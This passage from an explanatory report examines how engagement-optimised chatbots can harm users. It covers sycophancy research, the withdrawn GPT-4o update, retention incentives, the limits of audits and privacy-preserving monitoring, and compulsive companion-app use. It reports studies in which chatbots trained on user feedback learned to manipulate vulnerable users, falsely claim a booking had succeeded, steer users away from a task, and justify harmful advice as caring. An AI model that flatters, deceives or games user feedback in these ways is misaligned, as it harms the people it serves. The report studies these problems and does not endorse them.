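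Two safeguards had mixed results. The first, mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data. It did improve the benchmark scores, so the chatbot looked safer than it was. The second was a veto, in which another model read each conversation and removed harmful ones from the training data. The veto often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the four versions tested was clearly the best. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

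The team also let the trained chatbot write private reasoning before it replied. That reasoning nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect what produces an answer, so this is weak evidence of anything like a plan to manipulate. But it does suggest that a developer can't treat a model's stated concern for the user as a sign that its advice is sound.

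Experiments with simulated users show what training will do with a given pattern of feedback, but not how common that pattern is. Williams and colleagues wrote the rules that made some simulated users exploitable, and they admit that the setting with undecided users is unrealistic. The experiments don't show whether 2% of real users, or 0.02%, would keep rewarding a chatbot that encouraged them to take drugs, or whether such people would leave, confide in a friend, or change their minds after a bad week. Real feedback is also far sparser. When Meta's chatbot learned an unwanted habit from users' heart reactions, the habit was saying goodbye too often, which is very different from targeted manipulation.

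The researchers didn't test real people because it would have been expensive and, with subjects like these, hard to justify ethically. They cite a study by other researchers in which training on human raters' judgements produced models that misled the raters about factual and coding questions. In the researchers' own settings, larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. The mechanism therefore seems real, but the size of its effect in any actual product is unknown.

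### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 2 May, OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

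In that second account, OpenAI traces the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users can favor agreeable replies. OpenAI had seen saved memories make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that they did so broadly.

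Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the testers' unease against the favourable results. It decided to release the new version, and later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, in a passage quoted on OpenAI's community forum, the company blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" and too little attention to how people's use changes over time.

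This is good evidence that users can approve of a model that its maker later judges bad for them, but weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. User feedback was also one of the signals that led OpenAI to reverse the update within days, so users' reactions helped correct the mistake as well as cause it. OpenAI then said it would test for sycophancy before each release and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests looked good.

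### Do people prefer to be flattered?

Experiments with real people mostly support OpenAI's suspicion that users favor agreement, although the result depends on what researchers compare agreement with. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot for eight turns. According to a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the chatbot was instructed to treat the person's conduct either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

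People who talked to the approving chatbot trusted it more, rated its replies about 9% higher in quality, and rated their likelihood of returning with similar questions 13% higher. But they were also 25% more convinced that they had been in the right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Some of that harm falls on the other person in the quarrel, but a user who loses a friend through bad advice is harmed too.

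The comparison exaggerates the appeal of flattery because the alternative to an approving chatbot was one that condemned the user, and people may simply dislike condemnation. Cheng, Lee and colleagues left out a neutral version because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to three unlabelled chatbots and choose one to continue with. One was sycophantic, one was challenging, and one was neutral, offering several perspectives without taking sides. Of the participants, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected from an even split. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who wanted the most objective advice were more likely to choose the challenging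 one.

More flattery doesn't necessarily win more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared the default behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with three versions instructed to put accuracy first, be mildly sycophantic or be extremely sycophantic. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, accuracy was 82% for the accuracy-first version, 60% for the default and 9% for the extremely sycophantic version. Participants then discussed policy questions with one of the four versions or got its comments on emails they had written.

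Participants rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, and less trustworthy than the default. But the two sycophantic versions scored no better than the default, which was already fairly sycophantic. A company guided by user ratings would therefore have a reason to avoid blunt accuracy, but little reason to make its system much more sycophantic than the default. However, each study had only about 50 people per version, so modest differences could have gone undetected. Participants' final emails were about equally good whichever version had advised them, so the sycophancy did no measurable harm on that task.

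People are less forgiving of a chatbot's errors when they can detect them. In a 100-person experiment in *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), participants whose model went along with factual mistakes relied on it only 58% of the time. Their stated trust in it fell during the task, while trust rose in the comparison group. When a chatbot assures a user that her sister was the unreasonable one, she can't look that up as she could a fact.

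Some users notice sycophancy even when the chatbot makes no obvious error. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT and found serious concern about sycophancy in about 9% of them, including worries that constant validation encourages people to cut off relationships. Other users welcomed it, and one defended it as a recognised psychotherapy technique. People who post about a chatbot's behaviour are hardly typical users, so the 9% is a poor guide to how common the concern is in general.

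### Does the need to keep users protect them?

Defenders of engagement training can reply that people leave products that serve them badly. If so, a company that trains for long-term retention, rather than for engagement in a single session, has to serve its users well.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts clicks now but reduces trust later. A system that optimises only for the next step always chooses clickbait, while one that optimises further ahead can learn to avoid it. This was one reason YouTube explored training over longer periods. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend that platforms track how many people visit as well as how long they stay, because long sessions combined with falling visitor numbers are a sign of moreish content. In Chai's tests, one reward model did best on session length and another on retention.

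But the threat that users will leave guarantees them very little benefit. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a user leaves only when a visit is worth less to her than her alternatives, so a company can keep all its users while doing them almost no good. At a moreishness of 0.8, for example, Feed A keeps her even though she gains nothing and could have gained 4.

The minimum also falls if her alternatives get worse, and a product may help make them worse. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week experiment in which 1,364 people discussed personal matters with an assigned chatbot every other day, or used none. Afterwards, those with the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with other people. The difference seemed to come from the chatbot making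 them feel nearly as well understood as the people in their lives did.

Suppose a companion app has a stronger effect of this kind, so that an hour with friends comes to feel worth 0.7 to the woman instead of 1. Feed B, with items worth 0.8, used to leave her at minus 2. It now leaves her at 10 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 1 by her own reckoning, so she stays even though the feed hasn't improved. The experiment found no effect this large, but its chatbots forgot each conversation when it ended, and it isn't known how much remembering past conversations would add.

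Training a system over a longer period can also increase the reward it gets from influencing the user. Exposing Bob to conspiracy theories is worthwhile over three steps, but not over one or two. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that if a system can permanently move a person into a state where the average reward is higher, doing so will yield more reward over a long enough period, whatever the person thinks of the change beforehand. A retention target rewards a product equally for being worth returning to and for changing its users into people who return.

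Users can only leave over harms that they notice and blame on the product. Someone who arrives at the airport without a ticket will know that the booking chatbot failed, but someone who has drifted away from a brother over two years of sympathetic late-night conversations with a chatbot may feel grateful for its support. And if the harm affects only a few people, their leaving has little effect on overall retention. For example, if a round of training leads to bad advice that drives away half of the 2% of users who are susceptible to it, but also raises retention by 2% among everyone else, overall retention still goes up.

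Competition could raise the minimum a product must offer its users, because a better rival gives them a better alternative. That works only if users can tell which product is better for them and can switch easily. A person who has spent a year with one character would lose the character and its memories by moving to another app. In the choice experiment, people picked the sycophantic chatbot mainly because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood, so a rival that gave better advice less agreeably might well have lost.

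## What is lost when nobody else sees the output?

Users leave a product only over harms they notice, and with most media other people help them notice. A stranger complains about a video, a friend calls a film manipulative, a researcher counts what a feed recommends, and a regulator demands the records. These people are useful partly because the media was not made to please them. When a system makes an output once, for one person, all four checks weaken, though in different ways.

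### What outsiders do

Suppose one viewer in 10,000 reports a harmful video. A clip with a million views then draws about 100 reports, enough for a moderator to look at it, and removing it protects everyone who would have seen it next. If a system makes a million slightly different clips for a million people, the only person who can report each clip is the person it was made to attract. At the same rate, about 100 reports still arrive, but each is about a different clip, and a moderator may attribute them to the unusual tastes of 100 people. Removing a clip protects nobody, because nobody else was going to see it. The reports can still help a provider that reads them together and looks for what the clips have in common.

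Friends who have seen the same film can argue about it, but a friend of the woman with the companion app has only her account of the story, unless the woman shows them the screen. If she asks the app about a quarrel with her sister, its answer is based only on her side, and the friend then gets only her summary of that answer. Friends can still see effects, such as her yawning at work, but they may not connect them to the app. Professional critics are worse off, because the character a reviewer describes after using the app for a month will differ from the one a reader gets.

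Researchers who study a public feed can draw a random sample and let others recheck the same items. They can get private chats only from users or from the company that runs the service. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, covers 2.6 million users, but nearly 95% of them contributed only one conversation. The paper adds that WildChat's users know others will read their conversations, which may change what they write.

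The Family Online Safety Institute's *The AI Personalization Safety Debate* describes a problem for regulators, who can't easily inspect or reproduce what any one user saw. They can still ask what the provider trained the system to do, and that may tell them more than transcripts would. For example, a document might show that a reward model predicts whether the user will send two more messages, which would be hard to infer even from many pleasant replies.

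### Why standard audits miss the harm

Chatbot auditors typically write a list of prompts, run them, and score the replies. Cha argues that this approach makes three assumptions that personalisation undermines.

The first assumption is that auditors can specify harm outside real interaction. They usually test a fresh account with no memory, which in the earlier notation means sampling replies from *p*(*y* | *x*, *h*) with an empty history *h*. The woman with the companion app gets replies that depend on months of history. Cha cites research in which personalisation changed a model's behaviour even on standard benchmarks.

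Auditors also assume that harm is uniform within groups. They often compare replies across broad categories such as race or gender, although two people in the same category may react differently to the same reply. These categories may also be the wrong ones for self-regarding harm. A recent bereavement could matter more than gender, and no demographic comparison would detect it.

Auditors treat harm as if it doesn't change over time. Cha imagines a user who at first enjoys food recommendations drawn from their own culture but later finds the same recommendations stereotyped. A one-off audit would record only one of these reactions.

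One answer is that a sufficiently personal system could learn what harms each user. Cha replies that this would burden some people much more than others. Users the defaults already suit would have little to do, while users in a minority would get more bad replies, correct more of them, and reveal more about themselves. Cha would rather let users mark harmful moments as they happen and borrow descriptions of harm that other users have written.

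Cha's paper argues that audits miss harm but doesn't measure how much. The first assumption also looks fixable, since an auditor can give a test account a history. Marking harmful moments helps only people who recognise them, so it would do more for the user irritated by stereotypes than for Alice, who was sincerely pleased with the assistant that soothed her health worries.

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) define "trajectory neglect" as underestimating harms that depend on a history of use, because safety assessments concentrate on catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents. Their example is a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that others can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible reading of events and breaks no rule. But over many sessions, the assistant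 keeps validating the same account and learns which explanations the person accepts, until the person finds it harder to consider alternatives. They present this as an illustration, not as evidence that it happens.

Suppose a user brings 60 quarrels to an assistant in a year, and it takes their side in 55. A reviewer will find nothing wrong with any single reply. Reading all 60 will show that the assistant usually sides with the user, but not whether this is a fault, because the user may have been right 55 times and the transcripts contain only one side. Li and colleagues accept that a pattern isn't a harm in itself, and they want assessors to specify the bad outcome they are looking for. Cause is just as hard to establish. Someone who grows more isolated while using an assistant may be isolated because they use it, using it because they are isolated, or both.

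In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) show how researchers might measure a trajectory. They analysed transcripts from 110 people who talked weekly for four weeks to a chatbot that was built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and had memory between sessions. An AI model sorted each user message into one of five states, such as distress or help-seeking, and each reply into one of seven types, such as advice, agreement or a follow-up question. They then estimated how likely each type of reply was in each state. Over the four weeks, the chatbot asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions. When the distress came from within rather than from an outside event, the chatbot also became more likely to set limits or refer people elsewhere than to challenge them.

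No test of single replies could have detected this drift. The second finding is less reliable than the first, because the sorting model identified only about a third of the replies that pushed back, set a boundary or made a referral. The analysis also does not establish that having fewer questions to answer left anyone worse off.

### Substitutes for an audience

Six substitutes for outside viewers exist in some form in late 2026.

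| Substitute | What it reveals | What it misses | Cost in privacy | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donated chat logs | Real conversations over months or years | People who decline, and life outside the chat | High for donors and anyone they mention | Researchers use them regularly |
| Test accounts | How a system treats an invented person | Effects on a real person | Almost none | Established for feeds, harder for long chats |
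| Providers' automated summaries | Patterns across many conversations | Change in one person over time | Low if the safeguards hold | Anthropic has let three outside groups use its tool |
| User reports | Harms that users notice | Harms that they don't | Low, since users choose what to send | Mostly ratings of single replies |
| Regulators' access to data | Company records and samples | Whatever the law leaves out | Depends on the demand | Partial in the EU and the US |
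| Alerts to a chosen contact | A possible risk of suicide | Everything else | Staff may read flagged chats | Available in ChatGPT since May |

Donated logs come closest to showing how people's use changes over time. European data protection law gives people a right to a copy of the data a company holds on them, and Karnam and colleagues paid 300 ChatGPT users to request their data and share it. They received 825,000 exchanges from December 2022 to January 2026. Over that time, the share of conversations in which the user took up at least one of the chatbot's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%. Taking up a suggestion may be sensible, but a collection of single conversations could not have shown this change in the same people's habits.

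Most people don't donate their chat logs. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 767 of 2,884 eligible participants (27%) finished the study and donated their ChatGPT history. *The Rise of AI Companions: Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025) found that Character.AI users who donated chats tended to be single, to have used chatbots for longer, to confide in them more and to have lower wellbeing than those who declined. Donated logs may therefore exaggerate some problems. Chu and colleagues had 553 donated transcripts from Character.AI and Replika, another companion app, but could use only 145 after removing short chats and role-play unconnected to the user's own life. The transcripts also lacked context, because none recorded how the user had set up the character.

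Removing personal details from donated chat histories gives donors only limited protection. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and removed messages in which users stated who they were. A language model could still infer country and gender from the rest, scoring 0.86 and 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It also misidentified half of the women as men, so donors risk being described wrongly as well as exposed.

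Test accounts avoid this problem because their users are invented. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 accounts on the social network X for 24 days, with AI agents playing 14 characters. Some accounts with the same character gave a different age, gender or location, so any consistent difference in their feeds came from how X treated that detail. These details made little difference on average, but they did affect the feeds of particular characters, in different directions. A tester could do something similar with a chatbot by creating two identical lonely characters and giving only one of them a long memory. The test would show what the chatbot says to a lonely person, but not whether a real person would lose sleep or friends as a result.

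Providers can use automated summaries to study their own records. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Clio, a tool that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, built to study conversations without staff reading them. For each conversation in a sample, an AI model answers a question such as what the user wants done, leaving out private details. Software groups similar answers and drops any group with too few users or conversations. A model then writes a title and short summary for each remaining group, and another model removes summaries that still contain private information. Analysts see only the summaries and the counts. On about 19,500 synthetic chats with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, which other providers could easily afford.

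Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and opened it to a few outsiders. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports a pilot in which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and groups at Stanford and Oxford each studied about 250,000 conversations. They chose their own questions and were free to publish unwelcome findings. But they never saw a raw chat, which makes labelling errors hard to catch. A model asked to find a problem in every conversation will find one, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), and Anthropic withheld the answers to one of Oxford's questions because a badly phrased prompt had probably made them misleading.

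This method detects rare harms more easily than slow ones. If the smallest permitted group were 50 conversations, a pattern in just 0.02% of a 250,000-conversation sample could still appear, provided it was visible within a single conversation. But each study draws a new random sample, and nobody follows individual users through it. If the woman talked about her sister in October and her insomnia in December, the two chats would fall into separate groups even if the sample included both. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* states that the tool never analyses a specific individual's behaviour, which rules out tracking how one user changes over time.

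The privacy protection is also in dispute. Auditors at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted private facts from synthetic medical chats in a local copy of Clio, and they don't accept that the audit rules out such an attack.

User reports don't require access to anyone's records, but the usual thumbs-down button applies only to a single reply. Li and colleagues want forms that let people describe a sequence of replies without picking out one offending sentence. Such forms would help only users who look back and notice a pattern, such as the assistant taking their side 55 times.

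Regulators have some power to demand data, but it is mostly directed at other concerns. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that this requires risk assessments, audits and data access for ChatGPT's search function, whose 159.1 million users are only some of ChatGPT's total. A private conversation about a user's sister may well fall outside these requirements. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the owner of Character.AI, to supply information about their chatbots in September 2025. The commission can issue such orders without suspecting an offence, but this inquiry focused mainly on children.

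The nearest substitute for a watchful friend is an alert to someone the user has chosen. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced this feature in May. An adult user names one other adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects a serious risk of suicide, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and trained staff aim to review the case within an hour. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact gets a brief message saying that suicide came up, but none of the chat.

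Few people may know that ChatGPT lets users name a contact for emergencies. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that neither its reporter nor several other users had ever been prompted to set up the feature, and that it didn't work in voice conversations. OpenAI said adoption was good but gave no numbers. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide often think they are a burden on others, which could make them reluctant to name anyone. Because the feature is for emergencies, a contact would not be told if a user was drifting away from a brother or sleeping four hours a night.

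### When the provider can't see either

Encrypted services and models that run on the user's device are the hardest case, because several of these substitutes depend on a transcript the provider can read. In a mode like Meta's incognito chat, the provider can't summarise conversations on its servers or have staff review an alert. A regulator can demand the design documents and test results but not the chats. Users can donate their chats only if they have kept a copy.

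Testing is less affected, because a tester who opens an account on an encrypted service can read everything on their own screen. With a downloaded model, a tester can also replay a conversation from the same point with one detail changed, which Morosini and colleagues could not do on X. But no tester can find out which modified version of the model a particular man runs on his laptop, or what he has told it over the past year.

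Some checks could move onto the device. FOSI describes two techniques that let a company learn about a population without collecting everybody's raw data. In federated learning, each device sends back only adjustments to a shared model. Differential privacy adds random noise so the result reveals very little about any one person. FOSI notes that critics consider both immature. A simpler tool could count the nights someone stayed up past their own bedtime and show the count only to them. That would help with harms the user hasn't noticed, though anyone who controls the software can switch the counter off.

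A person running a free model at home is the hardest case to oversee, but one of the usual causes of harm is missing, because no provider has an interest in prolonging his use. The model may still have learned to please people before he downloaded it.

### Privacy as a protection

Audiences do harm too, and for some people the absence of one is the main benefit of private media. A man who suspects he drinks too much can ask a chatbot without his wife or employer finding out. A woman planning to leave a violent partner needs to be sure nobody close to her sees the conversation. A gay man in a hostile family who wants to read a love story is in danger from viewers who might comment on it or report it. Many users in the Elon survey had told an AI things they would not tell other people, and some might otherwise have told nobody.

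Privacy also lets people try out a thought and drop it without performing for an audience that may reward them for going further. Li and colleagues cite research on social media in which people whose moral outrage won approval went on to express more of it.

Monitoring can drive away the people it is meant to protect. FOSI cites a survey in which six in ten students did not feel comfortable expressing their true thoughts online when monitored, and other work suggesting that surveillance inhibits women, minorities and the young the most. Someone who expects a reviewer to read their chats may stop asking about the things that worry them, and would then lose the help while the reviewer sees only harmless chats.

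Mistakes would also be common. A hypothetical detector might catch 90% of the users a chatbot is harming and wrongly flag 5% of everyone else. If 20 in 1,000 users were being harmed, it would flag 18 of them and 49 others. Nearly three-quarters of the people flagged would not be being harmed, but a stranger might read their chats or a relative might get a worrying message. The detector would also have to process the conversations of all 1,000 users to find those 18.

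A store of intimate records is dangerous in itself, as the bid for Character.AI's chat logs showed. A leak is harder to undo than lost sleep, because nobody can recall a leaked transcript. According to FOSI, policymakers also worry that a system that reads teenagers' emotions to help them may need the same data as one built to exploit them. Li and colleagues want much more research on trajectories, but warn that it must not become an excuse for unlimited surveillance.

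These arguments are strongest against monitoring everyone. They are much weaker against donated logs, user reports and chosen contacts, which all depend on the user's consent. But people who see nothing wrong have little reason to sign up, so voluntary checks tend to miss the harms where an outsider is most needed.

Most chats today also lack the privacy that this case defends. The woman with the companion app has already given up her privacy to the company that runs it, the one party that may profit when she stays up late, while no disinterested reader sees her chats. Including them in a well-protected summary would expose her only slightly more. The man runs his model on his own laptop, so any outside check would be the first intrusion on his privacy and would require much stronger evidence of harm.

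## Do people use these systems compulsively?

Use is compulsive when it continues despite the user's wish or attempt to cut down, or despite harm the user recognises. Long hours alone don't make it compulsive. A retired man who chats with a companion app for three hours a day, enjoys it and neglects nothing is only a heavy user. The woman who put her phone down at half past twelve would meet the definition if she repeatedly resolved to stop at eleven and failed. An app's usage log would record her hours but not her resolutions, so researchers have to ask people about their use or run experiments.

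### People who say they can't stop

Some people describe themselves as hooked on chatbots. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 entries about addictive chatbot use from 14 Reddit forums. In 125 entries, people had become absorbed in fictional worlds that they built with a chatbot, which the researchers call escapist roleplay. In 86, they had formed a strong emotional attachment to a character. In 13, they were drawn in by knowledge, a pattern the researchers call an epistemic rabbit hole. The type was unclear in the rest.

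Shen and colleagues think much of the attraction comes from what they call the AI genie, which is that users can get exactly what they want with hardly any effort. One person kept thinking about how to continue the countless stories they had started. Unlike a television series, a story that its reader directs never has to end, and the reader can start another version in a second window.

Researchers often judge whether such accounts resemble addiction by using six components proposed by the psychologist Mark Griffiths: salience (the activity dominates a person's thoughts), mood modification, tolerance (needing more of it for the same effect), withdrawal, conflict with the rest of life, and relapse. Among the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described salience, 32% conflict, 23% relapse, 19% withdrawal and 14% mood modification. Two people dreamed that they had gone back to the chatbot.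 Shen and colleagues list no cases of tolerance.

Teenagers give similar accounts. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) examined 318 posts on a Character.AI forum by users who appeared to be 13 to 17. In 60 posts, users were frustrated with their own use, often because they wanted to stop and couldn't. In 40, they put the app ahead of everything else, and 15 described quitting and coming back. One teenager had spent 89 hours on the app in a week, and another had skipped classes for it. Five posts described needing more and more time, and 13 described casual use that had become serious. Some teenagers stopped or cut down, often after they recognised the harm, became busier offline, or lost patience with changes to the app.

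These posts show that compulsive use exists, since their writers tried to stop and failed, but not how common it is. Both teams searched for words such as "addiction", "obsession" and "hooked", so nearly every entry they found was bound to describe a problem. Contented users have no reason to write such posts, and many unhappy ones never post. Dividing 318 by the Character.AI forum's more than 2.5 million members would therefore give a meaningless percentage. The researchers also couldn't check the stories or the writers' ages, which a language model first inferred from the text.

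A usable estimate of compulsive use would need a representative sample of adults and questions about failed attempts to cut down. How often people use AI gives only a loose upper limit. In the survey by Kirk and colleagues, only 4% of British adults used AI daily for company or support. Compulsive use for those purposes was presumably rarer, because many daily users are content with their habit, but the 4% excludes people who binge only at weekends and people who use AI compulsively for other purposes.

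*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used automated analysis of more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the most emotional signals. If 0.5% of ChatGPT's billion weekly users had a serious problem, that would be 5 million people, but averages across all users would barely change.

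### Which comes first, the companion or the unhappiness?

Studies that compare users with one another avoid some of the bias in Reddit posts. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated chats. 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their relationship with their most-used chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Of those who donated chats, 93% had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classed as companionship.

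People who used chatbots more intensively reported higher wellbeing, but those who used them mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing than others who used them just as intensively. The researchers' statistical model also lets the link between intensity and wellbeing differ by main purpose. Among people with other main purposes, wellbeing was 0.30 higher for each standard deviation of intensity. Among companionship users, the difference was 0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01, which is effectively zero. By this estimate, the heaviest companionship users were about as well off as the lightest ones.

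Reverse causation could produce the same pattern. A man who has just lost his wife may download a companion app because he is miserable, then appear in a survey a month later as a companionship user with low wellbeing. Consistent with this, people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots mainly for company. Three of the six wellbeing questions also cover loneliness, social support and belonging, on which an isolated person would have scored badly before opening the app. Companionship users were 0.48 lower on wellbeing in the main model, but 0.22 lower in another model that included the size of people's close networks and left out intensity. The models differ in more than one way, but the comparison suggests that people's social circumstances explain a good part of the gap.

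Following the same people over time should help separate cause from effect. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, 439 of whom answered a second survey an average of 12 months later. Use in the first survey did not directly predict wellbeing in the second, but there was a small indirect link. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and heavy users in the second survey spent less time with other people in person and had lower wellbeing. However, the second survey measured use, social contact and wellbeing together, so people who were already withdrawing from others could again account for the link.

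By the follow-up, 108 of the 439 people had given up Character.AI, which is evidence against the idea that most users are unable to stop. People who scored one standard deviation higher on intensity in the first survey had roughly twice the odds of still using a chatbot a year later. Using chatbots mainly for companionship made no detectable difference to those odds, but it should have raised them if emotional attachment were what made the app hard to leave. However, nearly two-thirds of the original sample didn't answer the second survey, and they may have differed from those who did.

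### Liking less and wanting more

Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but a person can want something without much liking it, as when a smoker craves cigarettes he barely enjoys. If companion apps can have this effect too, a company that treats every return visit as a sign of satisfaction will be wrong about some of its users.

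In the most informative trial so far, Kirk and colleagues tested this by trying to vary how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user while keeping everything else the same. They used a steering vector, which changes the model's internal calculations. Written instructions would have worked poorly, because a participant who found the chatbot cold could ask it to be friendlier.

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers collected pairs of replies to the same message, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. A relationship-seeking reply might joke, express feelings or show an interest in becoming closer to the user. Training then searched for a list of numbers *v*, the steering vector, that made the warm reply more probable when added to the activations and the cold reply more probable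 when subtracted. In the trial, the model replaced its activations *a* at one layer as follows:

new activations = *a* + *λv*

Setting *λ* to 1 gives the warmest version, −1 the coldest, and 0 the ordinary model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. When users in a simulated test asked for a different manner partway through a conversation, models that followed written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point warmth scale. The steered model, at settings slightly stronger than those in the trial, shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

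The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five values of *λ*. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional or political topics and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers measured liking by having participants rate, after each conversation, how engaging and likeable the model was from 0 to 100. They measured wanting by having participants rate each week how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, a feeling the researchers call separation distress.

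In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Ratings fell by 0.17 points a session for the relationship-seeking versions and rose by 0.19 for the relationship-avoiding ones, so the rise accounts for about half the narrowing. A company that had compared the two only in single conversations would have overestimated the lasting appeal of the relationship-seeking versions.

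Separation distress, by contrast, increased. It was 6 points higher on average with the relationship-seeking versions, and it rose in all groups by about 2 points a week, slightly faster with the warmer versions. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model, and sadness at losing it doesn't necessarily indicate dependence. But participants also felt less understood as the month went on, especially with the warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues contrast this with human relationships, in which excitement fades but closeness can deepen.

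Participants' stated plans and behaviour provide some further evidence of wanting. Those who had talked to a relationship-seeking version were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points out of 100. At the end of the study, 44% of participants chose to spend extra, unpaid time saying goodbye to the model rather than finish immediately. The odds of this were twice as high as in a separate group that had met the model only once, although the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two groups.

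Liking and attachment both peaked at a moderate warmth setting, with *λ* at 0.5, and fell at the warmest one. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 commercial and open models, and estimated that the typical model released in 2025 corresponds to a *λ* of 0.28, which is closer to the setting where attachment peaked than to the unsteered model.

### How many people showed the split?

Averages could hide the split between liking and wanting, or create it if some people liked the model less while others wanted it more. So the researchers also estimated each person's trend over the month.

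| Liking over the month | Wanting over the month | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Rose | Fell | 13.8% |

In the trial, 23% of participants wanted the AI more while liking it less, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues call dependency. That percentage is based on all participants, including people who talked about politics with a deliberately cold model. To isolate the effect of warmth, the researchers calculated the number needed to harm, an epidemiological measure equal to 1 divided by the difference in risk between two groups. They found one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

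One extra case for every 23 people is a difference of about 4 percentage points. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, it implies that roughly 25% of people showed the pattern with relationship-seeking models and 21% with relationship-avoiding ones, so most of those who showed it with a relationship-seeking model would probably have shown it with a relationship-avoiding one too. The effect was larger for the combination most like a companion app. A relationship-seeking model with emotional topics produced one extra case for every 11 people, compared with a relationship-avoiding model with political topics.

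The word "dependency" also overstates what the trial measured. The classification uses the direction of each trend, so it counts a person whose sadness rose slightly while their ratings fell slightly. It doesn't require that the person tried to stop and failed. Participants could hardly have used the model compulsively, since the researchers scheduled short sessions and paid them to attend. The trial measured a desire for more contact, which may or may not turn into compulsive use when an app is available all night.

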